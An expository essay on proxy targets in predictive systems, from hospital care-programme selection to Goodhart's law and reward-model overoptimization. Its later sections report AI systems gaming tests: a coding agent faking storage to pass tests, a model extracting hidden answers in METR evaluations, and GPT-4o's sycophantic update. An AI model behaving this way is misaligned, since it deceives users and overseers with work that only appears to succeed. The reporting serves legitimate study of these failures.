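Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a more general condition for delegating. They consider gambles that someone can accept or reject. The expected loss of a decision rule, L, is the total of the gains it would turn down and the losses it would accept, weighted by their probability. If the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when

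L(agent's rule) ≤ L(principal's own rule)

L compares each rule with a decision-maker who knows how every gamble will turn out, so it includes losses from bad luck. This doesn't affect the choice between rules, because the perfect score is the same on both sides of the condition and cancels. The condition therefore amounts to choosing the rule with the higher expected value. For the hospital, the perfect score of 200 cancels, leaving a comparison of 120 with 90 after the cost of review is deducted.

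An agent can satisfy this condition while making poor use of what it knows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent bets on rain for a principal who thinks rain is as likely as not. The agent always forecasts a 60 or 40 per cent chance of rain. The principal believes these forecasts are far too cautious, since it always rains after the higher one and never after the lower one. If a ticket that pays $1 for rain costs 50 cents, the principal would break even on average by buying every day, while the agent buys only before rain and makes an average of 25 cents a day. If the ticket costs 90 cents, the agent never buys and misses a profit of 10 cents on every rainy day, which is an average residual loss of 5 cents a day. The principal wouldn't have bought at that price either, so she is no worse off for having delegated.

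Delegating every kind of decision requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues show that even if the agent shares the principal's values, she must trust its expectations completely, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, she also needs near-perfect alignment. The hospital is delegating only the choice of patients for one programme, so it can accept an agent that would be unfit to run the wards.

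The comparison changes when the agent can make decisions that the principal can't. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can choose whether to open any of three boxes. Bob decides exactly as she does, but he can also open two more boxes with good contents. The average payoff per box is about 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob, and the difference comes entirely from the extra boxes. A care model also has more options than the doctors, since it can score all 10,000 patients while they mostly think of the ones who visit them.

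For such cases, Herrmann and colleagues subtract each rule's expected gains from its expected losses and prefer the rule with the lower result. This counts a missed gain twice, as a loss and as the absence of a gain, but an accepted loss only once. A principal who cares about expected value should compare it directly. The hospital would count the admissions each method prevents across all 10,000 patients, including those its doctors never see.

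## Choosing what the system should predict

The objective was the largest source of loss in the care programme, accounting for 50 admissions a year. Developers largely determine the objective when they choose the target variable, the quantity that the labels record.

In the care programme, developers replaced benefit with need, meaning risk of admission, and then replaced risk with next year's medical bills. Each substitution causes its own loss. Suppose that ranking patients by benefit would prevent 200 admissions a year, ranking them by risk 170, and ranking them by bills 150. The first substitution would then prevent 30 fewer admissions and the second another 20 fewer, however good the billing data is. If the hospital also wanted its patients to be in less pain, these figures would leave out a further loss because they count only admissions.

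Real systems make similar substitutions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, studied eight of them, including these four:

| System | What matters | What the model predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | a defendant's risk before trial | re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | maltreatment of a child | foster placement or multiple referrals within two years | whether to investigate the family |
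| Upstart | creditworthiness | repayment or future salary | whether to lend, and at what rate |
| ImpactPro | medical risk | healthcare costs | a place in a high-risk care programme |

Police make more arrests in areas they patrol more heavily, even when the amount of crime is the same, so a system that predicts re-arrest is partly predicting how heavily police patrol.

Developers want more from a target than validity. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan and Chancellor, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who also wanted targets that were simple, predictable, portable and cheap to obtain. If a target was too hard to predict, they might swap it for another. Such a swap is risky because accuracy can rise even if the new target is further from the system's purpose.

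### Cost in place of health

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) documented the loss from a proxy target unusually well because they had a commercial system's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like this one to about 200 million Americans a year. The system predicted a patient's total medical costs in one year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital studied automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its care programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

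The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It compared patients with the same score, first by what they cost the following year and then by how ill they were.

Black and White patients with the same score had similar average costs. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent by the paper's calculation. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

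The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust. An accurate forecast of costs therefore ranked Black patients below White patients who were equally ill.

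To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. They used two-thirds of the data for training and tested the models on the remaining third. The table shows the percentage of each outcome that belonged to the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

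| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

With the same number of places, the model trained on chronic conditions reached about 41 per cent more of those conditions than the model trained on total costs. That is a meaningful difference for a hospital that cares about illness. The paper nevertheless calls the three models' performance notably similar and stresses the near doubling in the share of Black patients.

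The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing only the label, to an index that combined health and cost, reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. The manufacturer's willingness to help is more consistent with an honest error than with a conflict of interest.

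These illness figures show that the system passed over sicker patients because it was predicting cost. They do not show how much health those patients lost, since the study did not estimate how the programme would have affected each of them.

Later work suggests that finding a bad target may not take much data. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three targets using a method called AEquity and 1,024 records, 3 per cent of those available. It reports that these records were enough to find the least biased target. The sample was balanced by race, which could be hard to arrange at a hospital with few Black patients.

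*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care programme to examine how the choice of features matters when the target is a proxy. An extra feature can make such a model worse. Distance from the nearest clinic might improve a forecast of costs, because people who live far away visit less often, but it would also lower the score of a sick patient in a remote village. The same feature might help her if the target were health.

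Such errors can occur even when the proxy is highly correlated with the goal, as costs are with health. *proxymate* (2026) warns that even a strongly correlated proxy can give systematically biased estimates.

### Leaving out part of what the principal values

A target that the principal wants can still cause loss if it leaves out other things the principal wants, which are called omitted payoffs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a company that hires the applicants whom a model expects to close the most sales. The company wants sales and can count them exactly, but a salesman who is rude to customers and colleagues may reduce the company's total sales even if his own figures are excellent. A more accurate forecast of his figures would not prevent that loss.

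They make a similar objection to a proposal by Kleinberg and colleagues for allocating hip and knee replacements. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested predicting death between one and twelve months after surgery and giving the riskiest patients' operations to others. They estimated that reallocating the operations of the riskiest 10 per cent of patients would avert 10,512 futile operations and postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

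Predicting the risk of death leaves out how much each patient would benefit from the new joint. Suppose one patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year and would gain 10 units of relief if she lived, while another has a 2 per cent chance and would gain 4. The expected gains are 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the first and 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 for the second, but ranking patients by lowest risk of death first gives the operation to the second.

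Wang and colleagues also object that nearly four people would wait for every futile operation avoided. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because each postponed operation goes to someone else who is eligible. Whether the exchange does harm depends on who would gain more from the operation, which can't be determined by predicting deaths.

Developers can combine several outcomes into one target, as the manufacturer of the care model did. They then need weights, such as how many months of pain count as much as one hospital admission. No dataset contains these weights, so the hospital has to choose them. Some values don't concern predicted outcomes. When Covid vaccines were scarce, American health workers were among the first to get them, partly in recognition of the dangers they had already faced. A model that ranked people by their risk of dying would not have taken that reason into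 account.

### Who is at risk and who would benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness can be the wrong target, because the sickest patients are not always the ones whom a programme helps most. For a bad outcome such as a hospital admission, the two quantities are

risk = chance of admission without the programme
benefit = chance without the programme − chance with it

In this invented example, four patients compete for two places.

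| Patient | Chance of admission without the programme | Chance with it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| G | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| H | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

E has advanced heart failure and will probably need the hospital whatever anyone does. G has diabetes and forgets her medication, so regular calls from a nurse could make a large difference. Ranking by risk selects E and F and prevents 0.15 admissions on average, while ranking by benefit selects G and H and prevents 0.50. The hospital might still prefer to help E and F because they are worse off, but it would have to value preventing one of their admissions more than three times as highly as preventing one of G's or H's.

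A field experiment at the City University of New York produced a similar result with real people. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed reminders to renew applications for financial aid, using data on over 53,000 students. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 per cent. If the university had reminded only half of the students, chosen at random, it would have kept half of this gain. Choosing the half with the largest estimated benefit would have kept about 68 per cent. The best policy, which gave priority to students with an intermediate chance of applying, would have kept around 75 per cent. Giving priority to those least likely to apply, who might seem to need reminders most, did very poorly.

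The best policy was based on the simple assumption that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If the factor is 1.5, a 10 per cent chance of applying rises to about 14 per cent, 50 per cent rises to 60, and 90 per cent rises to about 93, so the student in the middle gains most. This method needs a forecast of who will apply without a reminder, which is fairly easy to make, and an estimate of the factor from the experiment. It did better than a more flexible method that estimated each student's benefit separately, because those estimates were noisy.

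Risk is sometimes a reasonable guide to who will benefit. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared selecting people by risk with selecting them by predicted benefit in five randomised trials, which covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. People at higher risk seemed to benefit more in most of the trials, though the estimates were very uncertain, and the job training trial showed no visible relation between risk and benefit. Selecting by predicted benefit was clearly better only for the school classes. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the other trials had too little data, or too little information about each person, to predict who would benefit.

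They then simulated better predictions by letting the model use part of each person's actual outcome. With these predictions, selecting people by benefit did better than selecting by risk in all five trials. It usually still did better when they biased the estimates by deleting the treated people with the best outcomes and the untreated people with the worst. But decision-makers don't know outcomes in advance, and the benchmark rule cannot use them either, so the simulation probably overstates the residual loss from targeting risk.

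A system that estimates the right target badly can therefore lose more than one that predicts an easier target. A hospital with trial data on 300 patients might do better to rank patients by risk, or to combine a risk forecast with one estimated effect, as Athey and colleagues did.

Past care also affects recorded risk. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated patients with asthma as unlikely to return to hospital. Their risk was lower because doctors had sent them to intensive care more often. A hospital that used the low scores to send them home early would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) takes up this distinction between risk under past decisions and risk under a different decision, and studies whether analyses written by language models estimate the quantity needed for the decision. An analysis can run without errors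 and report high accuracy even if it estimates the wrong quantity.

### Comparing candidate targets

A hospital that is unsure which target to use can compare them before it puts any of them into practice:

1. Write down everything the programme should achieve, then list the candidate targets, including the current one.
2. Train one model for each target on the same patients, with the same features and training settings.
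3. Score a separate set of patients with every model, and select the same number of people under each.
4. Compare the selected groups on outcomes that none of the models learned to predict.

The last step matters because each model has an advantage on the target it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and each did best on its own target. A hospital could use blood pressure readings or blood sugar tests as a more neutral comparison.

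It can also concentrate on the patients about whom the models disagree. If there are 1,000 places and two lists share 600 names, each list has 400 patients who are not on the other, and the whole difference between the lists comes from these 800 patients. Nurses could read a sample of their files.

The hospital could measure benefit by enrolling the 600 and holding a lottery for the other 400 places among the 800 disputed patients. Suppose the programme turns out to prevent 20 admissions per 100 patients only on the health list, and 8 per 100 only on the cost list. Giving all 400 places to the health list would then prevent 80 admissions, compared with 32 for the cost list.

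When nobody can observe the true outcome, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing an algorithm against several acceptable proxies and one it should not predict, such as a sensitive attribute. If it were tested against only a single acceptable proxy, an algorithm could pass even if it also predicted the unacceptable one very well. In the care programme, the unacceptable proxy might be a patient's ability to pay.

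Some choices will remain open after all these comparisons. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studied predictions of neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, where the true label is unknowable for some patients. Models trained on equally justifiable labels performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes but sometimes gave drastically different predictions for the rest. A hospital can at least identify the patients whose scores depend on the choice of label and have doctors decide those cases without the model. A target that does well in every comparison can get worse later, once a system optimises heavily for it or people learn to game it.

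### Whether to predict at all

Wang and colleagues argue that for many decisions, choosing a better target is not enough. They use the term predictive optimisation for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Besides mismatched targets and the gap between risk and benefit, they raise five objections: the training data often comes from a different population, human lives are hard to predict, error rates differ between groups, people have little chance to contest a decision, and they may game the system. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems they examined. Their 2023 draft concludes that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should have to justify them. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write that the approach fails "on its own terms".

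The healthcare software company Epic claimed that its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A later study of the model in practice found an AUC of 0.63. Another study found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

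The usual reply is that the system should be compared with the human decision it replaces. Wang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. People also use proxies. A doctor who recommends the patients she sees most often is ranking them by visits, which has much the same fault as ranking them by bills, and her habit may be harder to change than a system's label.

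Obermeyer and colleagues compared the hospital's actual enrolment with enrolment by prediction alone. The hospital enrolled 1.3 per cent of its patients, largely on the decisions of doctors who had seen the system's prompts. Those patients had 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions. Enrolling the same number by highest predicted cost would have reached 4.7 per cent, and enrolling by worst predicted health 7.6 per cent. So selecting by predicted cost, though it was the wrong target, would have captured more illness than the actual process did, but it would have enrolled slightly fewer Black patients, 17.2 per cent instead of 19.2. However, eligibility rules also affected who got in, and the doctors may have been looking for patients who would benefit, which a count of illnesses doesn't measure. The study also has no comparison group of doctors who chose without the system.

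The reply is right about how to decide whether to keep a system, but it doesn't show that any particular system is better than the alternative. A model that predicts arrests better than a judge may still lead to worse decisions about whom to release. The objections don't settle the matter either, because Wang and colleagues record whether a flaw exists but not how much harm it does, many of their entries rest on partial evidence, and they don't score the human process for the same flaws. Their demand that developers produce the evidence is reasonable when a decision has severe consequences and people can't go elsewhere, as in pre-trial detention. They ask less of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

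Choosing a target can narrow the range of actions that anyone considers. A forecast of who will fail to appear in court suggests detention or higher bail, yet one study found that reminding defendants of their court dates reduced failures to appear. Comparing a judge's decisions with a model's would miss this loss, and so would a benchmark rule that chooses only between detention and release. A perfect model could therefore have no residual loss while the court detained people who would have appeared if they had been sent a text message. Before paying for a model to predict who will miss their court dates, a court could send reminders to everyone for a few months and see how many people still do.

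## Anticipating what optimisation does to an imperfect objective

Even a carefully chosen target can become a worse guide to the real goal once a system selects for it. Among all the hospital's patients, those with high bills tend to be sicker. But the care programme takes only the patients with the highest predicted bills, and an unusually large share of them have high bills for reasons other than illness, such as an expensive brand of a common drug. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the law to Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

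The law doesn't specify how bad the measure becomes. That depends mainly on what its errors look like and how hard the system selects.

### Why a score of 4 can mean a value of 2

Suppose the programme would benefit each patient by an amount V, but the hospital sees only a score, which is V plus an error E. V and E are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a patient scores 4, the expected values of V and E are equal, because both have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. These expected values must add up to 4, so the patient's expected benefit is 2.

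Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both means at zero, it is

expected value = score × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E)

If the errors had three times the variance of V, a score of 4 would have an expected value of only 1.

A hospital that budgets for a benefit of 4 will, on average, get only 2. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this effect with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. If the score is all the hospital has, taking the highest scores is still the benchmark rule, because a higher score means a higher expected value. The missing 2 units are therefore not residual loss. Halving every score corrects the budget without changing the ranking. The ranking would change only if the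 hospital knew that some patients' scores were noisier than others.

### When a few errors are very large

Now suppose the score equals V exactly for 99 per cent of patients, while a typing error adds 10 points for the other 1 per cent. These errors have almost the same variance as the normally distributed ones, and the correlation between score and value is about 0.71 in both cases. The table shows the average value of the patients selected from a population of 10,000 whose average value is zero.

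| Places | Perfect measure | Normal errors | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 1.88 | 0 |

The 100 patients with typing errors take up only a tenth of a programme with 1,000 places, which does little harm, but they fill a programme with 100 places, and the hospital would have done about as well by choosing patients at random.

Choosing even more strictly would begin to work again in this example, because every typing error adds the same 10 points. It would not work if the errors had heavy tails, meaning that they had no upper limit and very large ones were much more common than under a bell curve. If E follows the Cauchy distribution, a standard example of heavy tails, a patient who scores 20 has an expected value of about 0.1, compared with 10 for normal errors. This is because such a score is far more likely to come from a single huge error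 than from an extraordinary patient.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on these tails. With normal errors, the correlation between score and value among the selected cases fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors whose tails are thicker than those of the value itself, the correlation becomes negative, so stricter selection does harm. They suggest that when errors have thick tails, the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. For a correlation of 0.99, this minimum is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very cautious, since it would forbid almost any selection in the typing-error example, where taking the top tenth works well. But it does show that a high overall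 correlation doesn't guarantee that strict selection will work.

### Noise, range and cause

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can make a proxy diverge from its goal. Selecting on noise, as in the examples so far, is the regressional kind, which they consider unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact.

In the extremal kind of proxy failure, selection pushes the proxy outside the range in which it tracked the goal. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low at speeds beyond those it was built for. Similarly, a model will learn from ordinary patients that each extra prescription may mean a little more illness. It may then rank a patient with thirty prescriptions as very ill, when that patient may mainly need a pharmacist to cancel half of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this kind harder to anticipate than noise because the change can be sharp. More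 records of ordinary patients would not reveal it.

Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy without changing the goal. A teacher can raise her pupils' marks without teaching them anything. If a hospital rewards low blood pressure readings, a nurse can repeat the measurement until a low one comes up, which doesn't improve the patient's health. Causal failure requires an intervention, so it can't occur when the hospital only selects patients by existing scores.

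The adversarial kind involves other people with aims of their own, such as the loan applicants who clear their credit card balances for a week. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A more accurate measure may not help if people can manipulate it too.

### Over-optimised reward models

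Chatbot developers can't ask a person to judge every answer during training, so they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimise the chatbot for the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this optimisation can go before it does harm.

Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these judgements. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

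They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either way, the answers move away from those the chatbot originally gave. A standard measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and d is its square root. The gain in the gold score closely followed these curves:

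best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of about 150 answers (d = 2) produces a gain of 1. Keeping the best of about 22,000 (d = 3) produces a gain of only 0.75, though the winning answer has a higher proxy score.

Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

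If the proxy's errors were normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score, so such errors can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They could not measure how far the gold model's judgements differ from what people want, because the gold model stood in for people in their experiments.

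Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extended the finding in 2024 to methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. In the same paper, correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, with the highest gold score. The gain at that n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, repeating the improvement made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require increasing the number to about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well and would require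 150 million, which is hardly more practical. Aouad and colleagues didn't test their result with human judges or by training a chatbot.

Other work describes failures in actual training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model earned separate points for searching, for citations that looked well founded and for the right format. Its training score held at about 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers on unseen questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, so the chatbot kept apologising until training collapsed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. An independent check rejected a larger share of answers where the proxy score had risen than of answers overall.

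*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. Nobody had written down the requirement that the program save the data it was given. The agent regenerated the test's predictable values instead of storing them, which made the program six times faster while still passing every correctness test.

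These are cases that researchers picked because something went wrong, so they don't indicate how often optimisation fails.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

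According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not quantify each change's contribution. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

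OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it required before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The user trial offered poor protection because its measures included the thumbs ratings, which were also part of the new training objective. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up by agreeing with people would probably do well in the trial. The experts' impressions were vaguer, but they were not part of the objective.

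OpenAI has since said that it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. This will sometimes delay a good model because a few testers suspect something is wrong with it.

### Whether cheating counts as success

A measured result can also depend on how the evaluator scores answers that exploit the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, met this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time.

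Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
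| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Part of the difficulty is the shortage of long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating also left METR without data on several informative long tasks.

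Counting cheating as failure is right for a company that wants working software, because an answer obtained by cheating is useless to it. But this may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model passes the test, which few people need to know. Evaluators should choose between these treatments before seeing the results, because otherwise they could report almost any figure between 11 and 270 hours.

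### How far to optimise

Moderate optimisation of a good proxy usually improves real outcomes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. Maier and colleagues describe a "benign" case, in which the goal has heavier tails than the error and even strong optimisation stays useful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails. They prove that further optimisation can keep adding real value when errors are light-tailed.

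This argument is strong for the care programme. Choosing 1,000 patients out of 10,000 is about as strict as keeping the best of ten answers, and Gao and colleagues tested selection up to the best of 60,000. The argument is weaker for a system that trains over very many attempts or can interfere with its own test. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward signals may well have heavy-tailed errors, in which case a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before training.

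The simplest precaution is to limit the optimisation, though this gives worse results when the precaution turns out to be unnecessary. If the scores contained typing errors, the hospital could fill its 100 places at random from the top 1,000, which would raise the average value of those chosen from 0 to 1.62. If the errors were normally distributed, the same lottery would lower the average from 1.88 to 1.24.

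Chatbot developers often penalise KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they suspected that the result was sensitive to their training settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a penalty may not help at all when errors are heavy-tailed. The right limit on divergence also depends on the amount of data. In Aouad and colleagues' analysis, each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies raising the limit by only the same fixed amount.

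Several measures can do better than one if their errors are independent. Suppose two clerks enter every patient's data separately and the hospital uses the lower score. Only about one patient in 10,000 would have a typing error in both, and the 100 selected patients would have an average value of about 2.64, close to the maximum. The hospital would pay for data entry twice, and would gain nothing if the second clerk copied from the first. Reward models trained on similar data may also share errors, and Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining several of them reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. It may also be worth keeping one measure out of training as a check, although the system then learns nothing from it.

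Developers can also collect fresh judgements as the answers change and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay constant and the distances covered in each round sum to d. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore raises the score by the same amount, but it also doubles the number of judgements if every round needs the same number. Fresh judgements don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise. They also take people's time, and Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgement to become a main bottleneck as AI makes software cheap to write.

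*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of true labels to repair a proxy before optimising it, and finds that the remaining loss depends on which cases people label. In the typing-error example, a nurse who read 100 files at random would find about one error, but if she read the 100 files with the highest scores, she would find an error in every one.

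## Checking the labels, coverage and age of the training data

The nurse found typing errors in the scores of current patients. Errors in the training table can do more lasting harm, because a model may learn them and apply them to everyone it ranks afterwards. The recorded data accounted for 25 admissions a year of the care programme's loss. To reduce that loss, the hospital has to check whether the labels are right, whether the table includes the kinds of patients the model will rank, and whether the records still describe those patients.

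### Whether the labels are right

Suppose 5,000 people in a population of 100,000 have a disease, and the labels come from a test. The test is positive for 90 per cent of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 95 per cent of the people without it (its specificity).

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | 4,500 | 4,750 | 9,250 |
| Negative label | 500 | 90,250 | 90,750 |

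Almost 95 per cent of the labels are correct, but only 49 per cent of the positive ones are (4,500 of 9,250). If a model reproduced the labels perfectly, just over half of its flags would be wrong, but a developer who compared those flags with the labels would find no mistakes.

False positives cause most of the trouble because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Halving missed cases would raise the share of positive labels that are correct to only 50 per cent, while halving false positives would raise it to 65 per cent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same pattern when a language model labels online content that breaks a platform's rules. False positives inflate the count more when violations are rarer.

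If the hospital knows both error rates, it can recover the true number of cases with the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (share of positive labels − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)
= (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

The hospital then knows how many people are ill but not which ones. The error rates must also come from representative cases. If difficult cases produce more errors, rates measured on a convenient sample will give the wrong correction.

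A model can reproduce label errors only if they follow a pattern in its features. If the errors are random, a model with plenty of data learns how often each kind of patient gets a positive label. When 5 per cent of true negatives and 10 per cent of true positives are mislabelled, patients whose true risk is p get a positive label with probability 0.05 + 0.85p. This rises with p, so the ranking stays correct and a programme with a fixed number of places loses nothing. A fixed threshold does cause loss. A predicted probability of 10 per cent corresponds to a true risk of only about 6 per cent, so a hospital that treats everyone above 10 per cent will treat some patients whose true risk is lower than it intended.

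Label errors that differ between groups also distort the ranking of patients by risk. Suppose a test produces no false positives but detects 90 per cent of cases in one group and 60 per cent in another. A model trained on the test results would predict a risk of 9 per cent for a patient in the first group whose true risk is 10 per cent, and 8.4 per cent for a patient in the second group whose true risk is 14 per cent. It would therefore rank the higher-risk patient below the other.

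*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this kind of error by mislabelling 25 per cent of the ill people in one group as healthy in sets of medical images. The model's accuracy on the mislabelled group fell only a little when it could barely tell the groups apart, because it applied what it had learned from the other group's correct labels. Accuracy fell more when the groups were easy to distinguish. Deleting the column for race or sex therefore helps only if the other features don't reveal the same information.

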